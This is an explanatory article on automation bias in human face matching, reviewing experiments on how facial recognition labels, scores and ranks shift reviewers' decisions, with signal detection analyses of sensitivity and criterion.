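# Automation Bias in Human Face Matching: How Algorithm Labels and Scores Shift Human Judgment

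## What a reviewer sees and how the influence is measured

Automation bias in face matching is the tendency of a person comparing two face photographs to favour a facial recognition system's output over the photographs themselves. It can arise wherever software compares faces first and a person then makes the final decision, as when border officers supervise automated passport gates or police staff look through the faces that a database search returns. This person, the reviewer, is there partly to catch the software's mistakes. Since 2018, psychologists have run most of the experiments testing whether reviewers can do this while seeing the software's output.

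### Comparing unfamiliar faces

Face matching means deciding whether two photographs of unfamiliar faces show the same person (a same-person pair) or two different people (a different-person pair). The reviewer can normally see both photographs at once, so the task does not require remembering a face.

People easily recognise friends and celebrities, but not strangers. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, put the average person's error rate at around 20% to 30% on standard tests, even in favourable laboratory conditions. One person can look different from photograph to photograph because of lighting, expression, head angle and camera, while two strangers of the same sex, age and race can look very much alike. Fysh and Bindemann (2022), in *Understanding face matching*, found a strong link between accuracy and how alike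 the two faces look, and concluded that people base their decision on this likeness. Likeness comes in degrees, but the reviewer has to give a yes-or-no answer. A facial recognition algorithm also turns a degree of likeness into a yes or no, but each step is explicit.

### From two photographs to a score and a label

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a face recognition algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face in each image. A feature extractor, now a neural network, converts the pixels of the face into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on large collections of photographs with known identities, so that two photographs of one person yield similar templates despite differences in pose, light or age. A comparator then measures how far apart two templates are, for instance by treating each as an arrow in a many-dimensional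 space and measuring the angle between them. It produces a single number, the similarity score, which is higher for faces that are more alike.

Each developer chooses its own scale for similarity scores, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 0 to 19,000, and no standard defines what a given value means. A score is therefore not the probability that two photographs show the same person, even when a screen presents it as a percentage. A low score does not prove that the people are different, because a badly focused photograph also lowers it.

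The system's owner picks a threshold, and the system labels pairs that score above it "same person" and the rest "different people". Hua and colleagues used a research network with a threshold of 0.4. On their test, different-person pairs scored between −0.12 and 0.39 and same-person pairs between 0.42 and 0.84, so the network labelled every pair correctly. But a pair at 0.42 and a pair at 0.84 get the same label, so a reviewer who sees only the label cannot know that the first pair scored just above the threshold.

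With harder photographs, the score ranges for same-person and different-person pairs overlap, so no threshold avoids every mistake. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives ("same person" for two different people) but more false negatives ("different people" for one person), so system owners set it according to which mistake is worse for them. Most of the evidence about automation bias comes from error trials, in which the displayed output is wrong.

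The reviewer's job also depends on how many faces the system compares. In verification, or one-to-one matching, it compares two photographs, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against the picture stored in the passport. In identification, or one-to-many matching, it searches a database for the person in a photograph and returns a list of candidates. NPL (2025), a test report by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, describes two settings that shape this list, the number of top matches and a minimum score. According to the National Academies, criminal investigators usually work without a minimum score. The search then always returns the most similar faces, in order, even if the person is not in the database.

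Reviewing a list is harder than checking a pair because each additional candidate is another chance to make a false match. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 1% of different-person pairs, the chance of at least one false match over a list of 50 wrong candidates is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With a list, the reviewer also chooses between faces rather than accepting or overturning the answer given with a labelled pair, so results from one task do not automatically apply to the other.

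A reviewer's screen may show labels, scores and ranks. Labels are the simplest. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, imitated a passport-gate operator's display by putting "same", "different" or "unresolved" in the corner of the screen, in green, red and yellow. A score may appear alone or beside a label, and it is a confidence score if the display presents it as the system's confidence in a match. Candidate lists add rank, the position of each face in order of similarity, which shows the reviewer which faces the algorithm rated most similar even when no number appears.

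Experimenters usually simulate the algorithm instead of connecting participants to a working commercial system. They either invent its output or adapt it from real scores. Hua and colleagues adapted real scores, reversing the label on six of the 78 pairs whose scores were close to the threshold. Their simulated system was therefore right 92.3% of the time and wrong on pairs where a real one might plausibly fail.

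### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. In the 1990s Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, studied pilots of "glass cockpits", where computer displays replace many separate dials. They applied the term to errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Commission errors happen when people follow a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite what their other instruments show. Omission errors happen when people miss a problem because the automation failed to detect it.

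Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which people with an automated aid both missed events it failed to report and followed its wrong recommendations. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, half of them with an aid that prompted them when a gauge left its safe range or the aircraft passed a marked point. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the other instruments could not. On the six of 100 events where the aid gave no prompt, they missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for students who had only the instruments. On six other events the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times. They still did better overall than the unaided group, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid helped on the events it got right, so the overall average doesn't show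 the harm it did on the few it got wrong.

Both errors have counterparts in face matching. A reviewer who sees the label "same person" on photos of two different people and agrees has made a commission error. An omission error occurs when a passport gate admits an impostor and the supervising officer does not look closely because there was no alert. Experiments that put a "same" or "different" label on every pair mostly measure commission errors, because participants always have an explicit answer to follow.

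Newer work uses the term "reliance." Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, use "overreliance" for accepting incorrect advice. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, and reviewers are prone to both.

Counting how often reviewers accept wrong answers would exaggerate the bias, because people working alone get some of the same pairs wrong. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed one group pairs selected to be difficult, without labels, and that group judged 19% of the different-person pairs to be the same person. On such pairs, about one reviewer in five would agree with a wrong "same person" label even if it had no influence. The bias is the agreement above that rate, so every experiment needs a baseline and a way to score the answers.

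### Sensitivity and criterion

Two rates describe a reviewer's answers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of same-person pairs to which the reviewer correctly answers "same". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of different-person pairs to which the reviewer wrongly answers "same". In Howard and colleagues' unlabelled group, the TPR was 70% and the FPR was 19%. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who answered "same" to every pair would have a TPR and an FPR of 100%.

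Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, uses the two rates to measure both the reviewer's skill and how much they lean toward answering "same" or "different". It assumes that each pair of faces gives the reviewer an impression of likeness that can be placed on an internal scale. Same-person pairs tend to land higher on the scale than different-person pairs, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The reviewer answers "same" whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off, much as the algorithm does with its threshold.

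Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two distributions. A reviewer with a d′ of zero cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It expresses how much likeness the reviewer demands before answering "same", and a lower value means a readier "same". The formulas are:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

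c = −[z(TPR) + z(FPR)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% about +1, 16% about −1 and 98% about +2.

A hypothetical reviewer has a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%. Their d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and their c is 0, so they don't favor either answer. A second reviewer has rates of 98% and 50%, which give a d′ of 2 − 0 = 2 and a c of −(2 + 0)/2 = −1. The second reviewer distinguishes faces as well as the first but is much more willing to answer "same". With equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, the first reviewer is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, so accuracy alone would make the second look less able.

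The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters because a label could cause errors in two ways. It might draw attention away from the faces, which should lower sensitivity. Or reviewers might look just as carefully but require less resemblance to accept a match once they have seen "same person", which should shift only the criterion.

When the algorithm is usually right, a reviewer who copies its labels will show a higher d′ even if they are no better at matching faces themselves, because their answers now include the algorithm's information. Howard and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the measures separately for pairs labelled "same person" and pairs labelled "different people". Every pair within a set has the same label, so copying it cannot help a reviewer distinguish matching pairs from non-matching ones.

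The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Howard and colleagues had only 12 test pairs per volunteer, so they could not calculate individual scores and instead calculated d′ and c from average rates across volunteers. Other experimenters ask participants how certain they are and report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises how well people separate the two kinds of pair across many possible cut-offs. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect separation.

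### Three experimental designs

The most direct way to get a baseline is to compare separate groups, one with algorithm output and one without. Howard and colleagues gave 376 adults in Maryland the same face pairs on paper. One group saw no prior decision, a second saw labels that supposedly came from a computer, and a third saw labels that supposedly came from a person. The researchers included celebrity pairs as a check and dropped 33 volunteers who got those wrong. Participants see the label and the faces together, which resembles the working conditions of an officer whose screen shows both. Because nobody answers the same pair both with and without a label, the experimenters can see that a group's answers differ but not which people the labels influenced. They also need large, well-balanced groups so that they don't mistake ordinary differences in skill for an effect of the labels.

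Hua and colleagues had each of 129 participants judge a pair of faces unaided, as a baseline, then see the simulated system's label and give a final answer. Comparing the two answers shows whether participants changed a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse, after seeing the label. But they had already committed to a judgment by then. Kokje and colleagues explain that this could matter because advice shown together with the faces can act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls the judgment towards it, and answering unaided first removes that starting point. In Hua and colleagues' study, the photographs had also disappeared when the label appeared, so participants could not check them again. The measured effect may therefore be smaller or larger than the effect on someone who sees the faces and the label together.

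The third design assigns the output at random, or rotates it systematically, so that it is unrelated to how difficult a pair is. A real algorithm fails mostly on particular pairs, and people may find many of the same pairs hard. If reviewers do badly on its error trials, the cause may be the wrong label or the faces themselves. Fysh and Bindemann addressed this by preparing 15 versions of their task. Across their 30 students, each of the 210 face pairs appeared equally often with a correct label, an incorrect one and "unresolved", which served as a neutral baseline. Howard and colleagues rotated labels across two versions of each labelled survey, so their experiment combines this design with separate groups. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, extended the method to candidate lists. Their 149 participants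 compared a perpetrator's photograph with three faces that a search had supposedly returned, with confidence scores attached to the faces at random. Over many participants, every face gets the high score about equally often, so if people find the high-scoring face more like the perpetrator, the score must be the cause.

This control makes the experiments less realistic. Fysh and Bindemann's labels were wrong on 20% of trials, far more often than a good modern system would be on passport-quality photographs, and Stewart and Kukucka's scores carried no information. Such experiments show that the output changes judgments, but they cannot show whether a real system would help its reviewers on balance. They may also understate the output's influence. Kokje and colleagues cite evidence that participants adjust their reliance to a system's accuracy even when they aren't told what it is, so people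 who repeatedly see wrong labels may trust later ones less.

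## How a match or non-match label shifts the judgment

Most of the evidence on labels comes from two studies, one by Fysh and Bindemann and one by Howard and colleagues. Both teams found that people's answers shift toward a "same" or "different" label, but they explained the shift differently.

### Three experiments with passport-gate labels

In each of their three experiments, Fysh and Bindemann gave 30 students at the University of Kent 210 pairs of photographs. Each pair had one portrait taken in even light against a plain background and one photograph from a student identity card, with uncontrolled pose, expression and lighting. Only 15 of the pairs showed two different people, because impostors are rare at real borders, and the researchers matched these people for similar hair colour, face shape and eyebrows. The label was right on 60% of trials, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on 20%.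 The students knew that most labels were right and some were wrong.

The first group was told to ignore the labels, but the labels still affected their answers. On same-person pairs, they were right 81% of the time when the label was correct and 72% when it was wrong. On different-person pairs, they were right 69% of the time with correct labels and 61% with wrong ones. Accuracy with "unresolved" labels fell in between, but with 30 students, the differences between "unresolved" and the other labels were too small to be statistically reliable. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gap came from correct labels helping and how much from wrong labels hurting.

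A second group had instructions to check each pair carefully before answering, which is closer to what a passport-gate supervisor does. The gap in accuracy between correctly and incorrectly labelled pairs roughly doubled, to 19 percentage points on same-person pairs and 22 on different-person pairs. On different-person pairs, a correct "different" label barely changed accuracy (70%, against 69% for "unresolved"), while a wrong "same" label cut it to 48%. On same-person pairs, correct labels helped and wrong ones hurt by similar amounts.

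These students had also overruled nearly a quarter of the correct labels. Fysh and Bindemann suspected that seeing wrong labels early had made them wary, so in the third experiment they removed every wrong label from the first two blocks of 70 pairs. In the first block they also told students after each answer whether it was right. They brought wrong labels back in the final block without warning. *Time Pressure and Human-Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh, 2017), the doctoral thesis behind the article, gives the accuracy figures for that block. They appear here with those of the other two experiments.

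| Experiment | Pair | Correct label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |
| After correct labels and feedback | Same person | 94% | 85% | 62% |
| | Different people | 70% | 37% | 23% |

After the run of correct labels, students caught a wrong "same" label on 23% of different-person pairs. Each student saw only one such pair in the final block, so that is seven students out of 30. Accuracy on different-person pairs with "unresolved" labels had also fallen, to 37% (11 out of 30). The feedback had probably taught students that almost every pair showed the same person, which would make them more likely to answer "same" whatever the label. The wrong label accounts for the further drop from 37%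 to 23%, not the whole drop from 70%.

The article's closing discussion also gives smaller gaps between right and wrong labels for this experiment, 25 points on same-person pairs and 39 on different-person pairs, while the final block's figures give 32 and 47. Both sets of gaps are larger than those in the other two experiments.

It is less certain that the feedback made students more dependent on the labels. Students given feedback did worse on wrongly labelled pairs than those who had tried to ignore the labels, but not reliably worse than those who had checked each pair. In a further experiment in the thesis, Fysh removed wrong labels from the first block only and gave no feedback. In the remaining blocks, accuracy fell from 85% to 65% on same-person pairs and from 65% to 40% on different-person pairs, almost the same drops as when wrong labels had been present from the start. Seventy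 trials without a wrong label therefore had little effect on their own. Performance in the final block after feedback was also not reliably worse than in the final block of this experiment, so the evidence that feedback strengthens the bias is suggestive at best.

### The same faces under opposite labels

Howard and colleagues tested members of the public on a shorter, harder task. They used a commercial algorithm's similarity scores to pick 12 difficult pairs, six showing the same person and six showing different people. After excluding volunteers who failed the celebrity check, they had 120 people who saw the pairs without labels, 120 who saw labels supposedly from a person and 103 who saw labels supposedly from a computer. Each label appeared as text on a coloured page, green for "same person" and orange for "different people". The researchers rotated the labels, so each pair had a wrong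 label for half of the volunteers who saw labels.

Volunteers answered on a seven-point scale from −3 ("I am absolutely certain these are different people") through 0 ("I am not sure") to +3 ("I am absolutely certain this is the same person"). To calculate true and false positive rates, the researchers counted ratings of +1 ("somewhat certain" it is the same person) and above as "same" and all others, including "not sure", as "different".

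With "same" labels, volunteers correctly accepted 72% of same-person pairs and wrongly accepted 25% of different-person pairs. With "different" labels the rates were 66% and 17%. Both rates are higher under "same", which is what a readier "same" looks like. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion turn this impression into numbers. For "same" labels, z(72%) is 0.58 and z(25%) is −0.67:

d′ = 0.58 − (−0.67) = 1.25

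c = −(0.58 − 0.67) / 2 ≈ 0.05

For "different" labels, z(66%) is 0.41 and z(17%) is −0.95:

d′ = 0.41 − (−0.95) = 1.36

c = −(0.41 − 0.95) / 2 = 0.27

Howard and colleagues worked from unrounded rates and reported a d′ of 1.24 for "same" labels and 1.38 for "different" labels, with the same two values of c. Volunteers who saw no labels had a d′ of 1.39 and a c of 0.16, about halfway between the c values for the two labels. The shifts were similar for volunteers of different ages, genders and races.

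### Distraction or a moved criterion

Fysh and Bindemann explained their results through attention. They suggested that, by the end of the feedback experiment, students were attending to the labels instead of using the information in the faces. Faces hold people's attention better than most other things on a screen, which gave some reason to expect that labels would not matter. But earlier experiments had shown that conflicting words beside a face interfere with identifying it, and that people can turn their attention away from faces when it helps them with the task.

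Howard and colleagues tested whether labels draw attention away from the faces or only move the criterion, c. If labels draw attention away, d′ should be lower under either label than with no label. If they only move the criterion, d′ should not change, but c should fall under a "same" label and rise under a "different" label.

The data fit the criterion explanation. The 95% confidence intervals for d′, which reflect the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people, overlapped across the three conditions. The intervals for c under "same" and "different" labels did not overlap. The area under the curve varied by less than 0.02.

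Overlapping intervals don't prove that d′ was equal, and d′ was 0.15 lower with "same" labels than with none. A repetition of the task suggests that this difference was due to chance. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) gave the same kind of task to 150 people, 51 of whom saw labels beside unmasked faces. These 51 had a d′ of 1.74 with "same" labels and 1.66 with "different" labels, slightly above the 1.56 of the people who saw no labels. The two criteria differed by 0.21, almost the same as the 0.22 in the original study, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant by itself.

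In Fysh's thesis, wrong labels could have lowered d′ by shifting students' criterion, without making them worse at telling faces apart. For the students who checked each pair, d′ was 1.73 on correctly labelled pairs, 1.36 on "unresolved" ones and only 0.41 on wrongly labelled ones. Fysh grouped the pairs by whether the label was right, so in the wrongly labelled group every same-person pair was labelled "different" and every different-person pair was labelled "same". If the labels shift the criterion, the true positive rate falls and the false positive rate rises in that group, which lowers d′ even if people see the faces just as well as before.

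In Howard and colleagues' data, for example, correctly labelled pairs have a true positive rate of 72% and a false positive rate of 17%, which gives a d′ of 1.53. Wrongly labelled pairs have rates of 66% and 25%, which gives 1.08. The difference of 0.45 looks like a loss of sensitivity, but it equals twice the gap between the criteria for the two labels, and the same answers grouped by label show hardly any drop.

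Fysh and Bindemann's accuracy figures can be regrouped in the same way. In the experiment where students checked each pair, students who saw a "same" label were 85% accurate on same-person pairs, which is the true positive rate, and 48% accurate on different-person pairs, which gives a false positive rate of 52%. These rates give a d′ of 0.99 and a c of −0.54. The table applies this calculation to all three experiments and adds the published values from the other two studies. "Neutral" means an "unresolved" label in the student experiments and no label in the others.

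| Study | d′, "same" | d′, neutral | d′, "different" | c, "same" | c, neutral | c, "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, ignore the labels | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.08 | −0.30 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, check each pair | 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.94 | −0.54 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, after feedback | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | −1.15 | −0.68 | 0.11 |
| Howard and colleagues | 1.24 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
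| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | 1.74 | 1.56 | 1.66 | −0.06 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Sensitivity with a label is lower than the neutral value in two of the five rows and higher in the other three, so there is no consistent sign of distraction. The criterion is lower with a "same" label than with a "different" label in every row. Fysh and Bindemann's figures therefore support the criterion explanation better than the distraction explanation they proposed. The calculations start from group averages, and those for the feedback experiment depend partly on a single pair per student, so the large gap in that row is approximate.

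The experiment by Hua and colleagues also provides evidence against distraction, because the label appeared after the photographs had left the screen. Participants still changed a correct first answer to match a wrong label on 138 of 774 occasions. They did so for a third of the answers they had called a guess, compared with 7% of those they had called definite. A shift in the criterion would produce this pattern, because it changes the answer only for pairs whose similarity is near the cut-off, which are the pairs people feel unsure about.

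Distraction may still play a part in other conditions. Howard and colleagues' volunteers judged 12 pairs on paper with no time limit, whereas a supervisor at a passport gate watches a stream of travellers and has good reason to look at the label first. The student experiments are closer to the passport gate, but every pair in them had a label. If any label drew attention away from the faces, "unresolved" labels would have done so too, and comparing the labels would not reveal the effect.

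A shift in c also doesn't show what changes in the reviewer's mind. The reviewer may see the same likeness but require less of it to call a match, or the label may make every pair look slightly more alike. Either would lower c and leave d′ unchanged. Howard and colleagues describe the effect both ways, as a shift in the perception of similarity and as a bias at "higher levels of decision making". Their data are compatible with either.

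Labels can also shift later judgments made without them. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, had 56 Londoners judge 160 pairs, 90% of them same-person pairs. Participants judged each pair alone, then again beside a real algorithm's "match" or "mismatch" label. Their unaided judgments leaned toward "match" within the first quarter of the session. Some of this lean must come from the many matching pairs, but another group, who saw the same pairs with similarity scores instead of labels, shifted more slowly and less. Seeing "match" repeatedly apparently made people readier to accept the next pair before its label appeared.

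### How far the answers moved

For each of 12 pairs, Howard and colleagues compared the mean rating under a "same" label with the mean under a "different" label. The difference averaged 0.39 of a step on a seven-point scale, less than half the "full step" reported in their abstract, and was statistically significant for six pairs. Because this compares two opposite labels, the difference between one label and no label is presumably smaller. Individual ratings can change only in whole steps, so the average must combine people whose answer did not change with people who moved by a step or more.

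The full step comes from a different calculation. The seven possible answers allow six cut-offs between "different" and "same", ranging from the strictest, which counts only "absolutely certain" same-person answers as "same", to the most permissive, which counts everything except "absolutely certain" different-person answers. The researchers calculated c at each cut-off under both labels. At the two middle cut-offs, on either side of "not sure", swapping the label changed c by about as much as moving to the neighbouring cut-off did. A label could thus turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". However, only the "not sure" answers separate these two cut-offs, so the step between them is short if few people choose that answer. Nearer the ends of the scale, where people were more certain, the label's effect was smaller than a full step.

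Barragan and colleagues found the same thing with unmasked faces. The effect was about one step at the two middle cut-offs and less elsewhere, and the shift in mean rating was significant for only one of the 12 pairs. The effect was considerably larger when part of the face was covered. For clear photographs, then, a label can move an undecided reviewer by a full step, but it moves the average reviewer by 0.39.

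A shift of this size still matters when the label is wrong. A "same" label raised the share of different-person pairs that volunteers accepted from 19% without a label to 25%, about a third more false matches. Researchers in this field now expect labels to contaminate a test of human skill. To measure how well people could spot an algorithm's false matches by eye, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, used the same seven-point scale and six cut-offs but hid the algorithm's decisions from all 801 reviewers.

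### Why overall accuracy stayed the same

In Howard and colleagues' experiment, volunteers judged 75% of pairs correctly without labels, 73% with "same" labels and 75% with "different" labels. These overall figures don't show how the labels shifted judgments, because the researchers assigned labels without regard to the truth, and half of them were wrong.

Correct labels pushed people toward the right answer. They accepted 72% of the same-person pairs labelled "same" and rejected 83% of the different-person pairs labelled "different", an average accuracy of 77.5%. When the labels were wrong, they accepted 66% of the same-person pairs labelled "different" and rejected 75% of the different-person pairs labelled "same", an average of 70.5%. With equal numbers of right and wrong labels, average accuracy is 74%, very close to that of the unlabelled group.

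With a mostly accurate algorithm, the gains would outweigh the losses, as they did for the students in Skitka's flight simulator. The balance also depends on which pairs the algorithm gets wrong. Mueller and colleagues object to the random labels of the early studies because a real algorithm's errors tend to fall on pairs that people also find hard, where a reviewer has less basis for rejecting a wrong label.

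### Labels from a computer and labels from a person

The term "automation bias" implies that people favour a machine's answer because it comes from a machine. Howard and colleagues could test this by comparing their two labelled groups. Before starting, each volunteer answered one question about trust. In the computer group, 56% said they trusted a computer to identify a person, and in the human group, 53% said they trusted a human to do so. Outright distrust differed more, at 8% for computers and 18% for other people. In the unlabelled group, 73% said they trusted their own ability.

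The labels had nearly the same influence whether they came from a computer or a person. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised the true positive rate by 5.8 points when it came from a computer and 5.2 points when it came from a person. The false positive rate rose by 8.7 and 8.3 points, respectively. The group that trusted its source less did not follow the labels less. But the difference in trust was modest, and one question before the task may not capture how much people trusted the labels once they began to see them. The result still suggests that much of the bias is a response to being given an answer, regardless of the source.

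A later experiment found a similar effect with labels attributed to a more skilled person. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 people short simulated security-camera clips of someone walking down a corridor, then asked whether a photograph of a face showed the same person. For some clips, participants also read a statement that the face matched or did not match, which they believed came from a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces. When the photograph did show the person in the clip, a statement that the face matched made participants more accurate, more confident and faster. Participants had to remember the face from the clip, so the effect may differ in size when people compare photographs side by side.

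Trust in the source did matter in work by Carragher and colleagues, where people who trusted an AI system's decisions over another person's gained more from its help. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this work with Howard and colleagues' result. The two groups measured different things. Trust can improve a reviewer's accuracy only if the advice is mostly right, and Howard and colleagues' labels were right half the time.

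## When a highly accurate algorithm is wrong

The labels in the early studies were wrong far more often than a working border system is. Fysh and Bindemann's labels were wrong on 20% of trials and Howard and colleagues' on 50%, while Frontex, the European border agency, requires automated gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors and reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers. Carragher and Hancock (2022) raise this objection and others in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Neither team tested the same people with and without labels, or told participants how accurate the system was. Both also spread the errors evenly over the pairs, which no real algorithm does.

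### Where a real algorithm's errors fall

An algorithm gives a wrong label only when a pair's similarity score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Its false matches are the different-person pairs with the highest scores, and its false non-matches are the same-person pairs with the lowest. An experiment that assigns errors at random can label two people who look quite different as "same", a mistake that a good algorithm rarely makes and a reviewer can easily spot. This is less of a problem for the study by Howard and colleagues, which used a commercial algorithm's scores to choose difficult pairs.

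False matches may also be harder to catch than false non-matches. Barragan and colleagues point out that a false non-match often has a visible cause unrelated to identity, such as a poor photograph, an injury or a mask, which a reviewer can take into account. A false match from a modern system usually involves two people who share noticeable features, so there may be little to alert the reviewer.

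Edakoth and colleagues measured how hard these false matches are for people. They ran four commercial algorithms on nearly nine million comparisons of passport-style photographs, picked out different-person pairs that passed increasingly strict thresholds, and showed them to untrained reviewers. When a pair passed only a fairly loose threshold, one that lets through between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 different-person pairs, reviewers mistook it for a match 8.5% of the time. When a pair passed a threshold a hundred times stricter, they did so 21% of the time. Their ability to tell matches from non-matches, measured by d′, fell from 1.81 to 1.24. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but those that remain are harder for a person to detect. At the strictest setting, reviewers' error rates also varied nearly twofold depending on which of four similarly accurate algorithms had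 produced the false matches.

These reviewers saw no labels, so their mistakes reflect only the difficulty of the faces. The influence of a wrong "same" label would add to these mistakes.

### Five experiments with a simulated accurate system

Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments with a total of 608 UK residents recruited online. They preregistered their predictions and analyses for each one before collecting data. Participants judged 168 pairs from the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test, a set of difficult photographs taken on different days in uncontrolled settings. Half of the pairs showed the same person.

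Participants judged 84 pairs alone, as a baseline. In the aided phase, they judged the other 84 with an on-screen label that read "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different". The photographs and the label stayed on screen until participants answered. A control group, used to measure any change due to practice or tiredness, saw the word "offline" instead of a label. The researchers asked participants to correct the system when they thought it was wrong and, in every experiment except 2b, told them its exact accuracy.

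The labels came from a real neural network, but it classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers had to create its errors. For most of the experiments, they reversed the labels on the pairs that scored closest to the threshold, where a real system would be most likely to fail. In Experiment 1a, they reversed one same-person pair and one different-person pair in each half of the test, so the simulated system was right on 82 of the 84 pairs in each half, or 97.6%. In the other experiments, they reversed more labels to produce accuracies of 92.9%, 90.5% and 54.8%.

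The table gives the average accuracy and sensitivity of the people who saw labels, with the accuracy that the system achieved by itself.

| Experiment | System alone | People alone | People with labels | d′ alone | d′ with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: label only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 1.67 | 2.34 |
| 1b: label and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 1.63 | 2.52 |
| 2a: accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 1.70 | 2.28 |
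| 2a: accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 2b: accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 1.55 | 2.08 |
| 2b: accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 1.57 | 1.48 |
| 3: errors on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 1.58 | 2.27 |
| 3: errors on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 1.67 | 2.13 |

Every system that was right more than 90% of the time improved people's performance, by 6.6 to 10.4 percentage points. The control groups' performance changed by no more than 1.3 points. Adding a similarity score to the label in Experiment 1b did not significantly change the gain.

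But none of these groups was as accurate as its system. Only the groups with the 54.8% system did better than the system alone, and they had been far more accurate than it before they saw any labels. Accuracy with labels was about 83% when the system was right 90.5% of the time, and 83.5% and 86.6% when it was right 97.6% of the time. The gap between people and the system therefore grew from about 7.5 points to between 11 and 14. These comparisons are between different groups of people, so small differences mean little, but the final answers clearly did not improve as much as the algorithm did.

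In Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person again did worse than the system alone, regardless of how much they trusted automation, but a skilled subgroup did better. In a study by Mueller and colleagues, participants still made mistakes with help from an algorithm that got every pair right.

If a person and an algorithm make unrelated errors, and the evidence from each is weighted by its reliability, signal detection theory gives their combined sensitivity as √(d′₁² + d′₂²). In Experiment 1a, participants had a d′ of 1.67 alone and the system had a d′ of 3.96, so the ideal combination would reach about 4.30. Participants who saw the system's labels reached 2.34. The 4.30 figure overestimates what they could have achieved, because a yes-or-no label conveys less evidence than a score, and because people and algorithms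 find some of the same pairs hard. Still, participants would have reached 3.96 by copying every label.

In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data from all five experiments. They compared participants' performance with statistical models of how a person might combine their own judgment with a machine's, ranging from efficient to very inefficient. Performance was closest to the least efficient models.

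### What happened on the error trials

Carragher and Hancock calculated how accuracy on each pair changed between the baseline and aided phases. They swapped the two halves of the test between participants, so different people saw a given pair in each phase. This comparison separates the effect of the label from the difficulty of the pair, as the early studies did by rotating labels.

In Experiment 1a, correct labels raised accuracy by 14 points on same-person pairs and 3 points on different-person pairs. Wrong labels lowered it by 5 and 15 points, respectively. Part of this imbalance reflects a shift that also occurred in the control group, which became more likely to answer "same" as the session went on. This improved the control group's accuracy on same-person pairs and reduced it on different-person pairs. After subtracting the control group's changes, correct labels raised accuracy by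 about 12 and 6 points, and wrong labels lowered it by about 10 and 12.

The estimates for wrong labels rest on only four pairs, and results varied between them. Accuracy fell by 19 points on one wrongly labelled different-person pair but rose slightly on one wrongly labelled same-person pair. Accuracy also fell sharply on some correctly labelled pairs, and those falls must have had other causes. Experiment 3 provides firmer evidence because it had more error trials, with 16 pairs for each of its two systems.

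That experiment also tested the main argument for human review, that people can catch mistakes that look obvious to them. Algorithms sometimes fail in ways that people find surprising. Carragher and Hancock compared the network's scores with the unaided accuracy of 383 participants to see how often the same pairs were hard for both. On same-person pairs the correlation was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On different-person pairs it was −0.27, so the pairs the network scored as more alike were only slightly harder for people. More than 90% of people were right on some pairs that scored close to the threshold.

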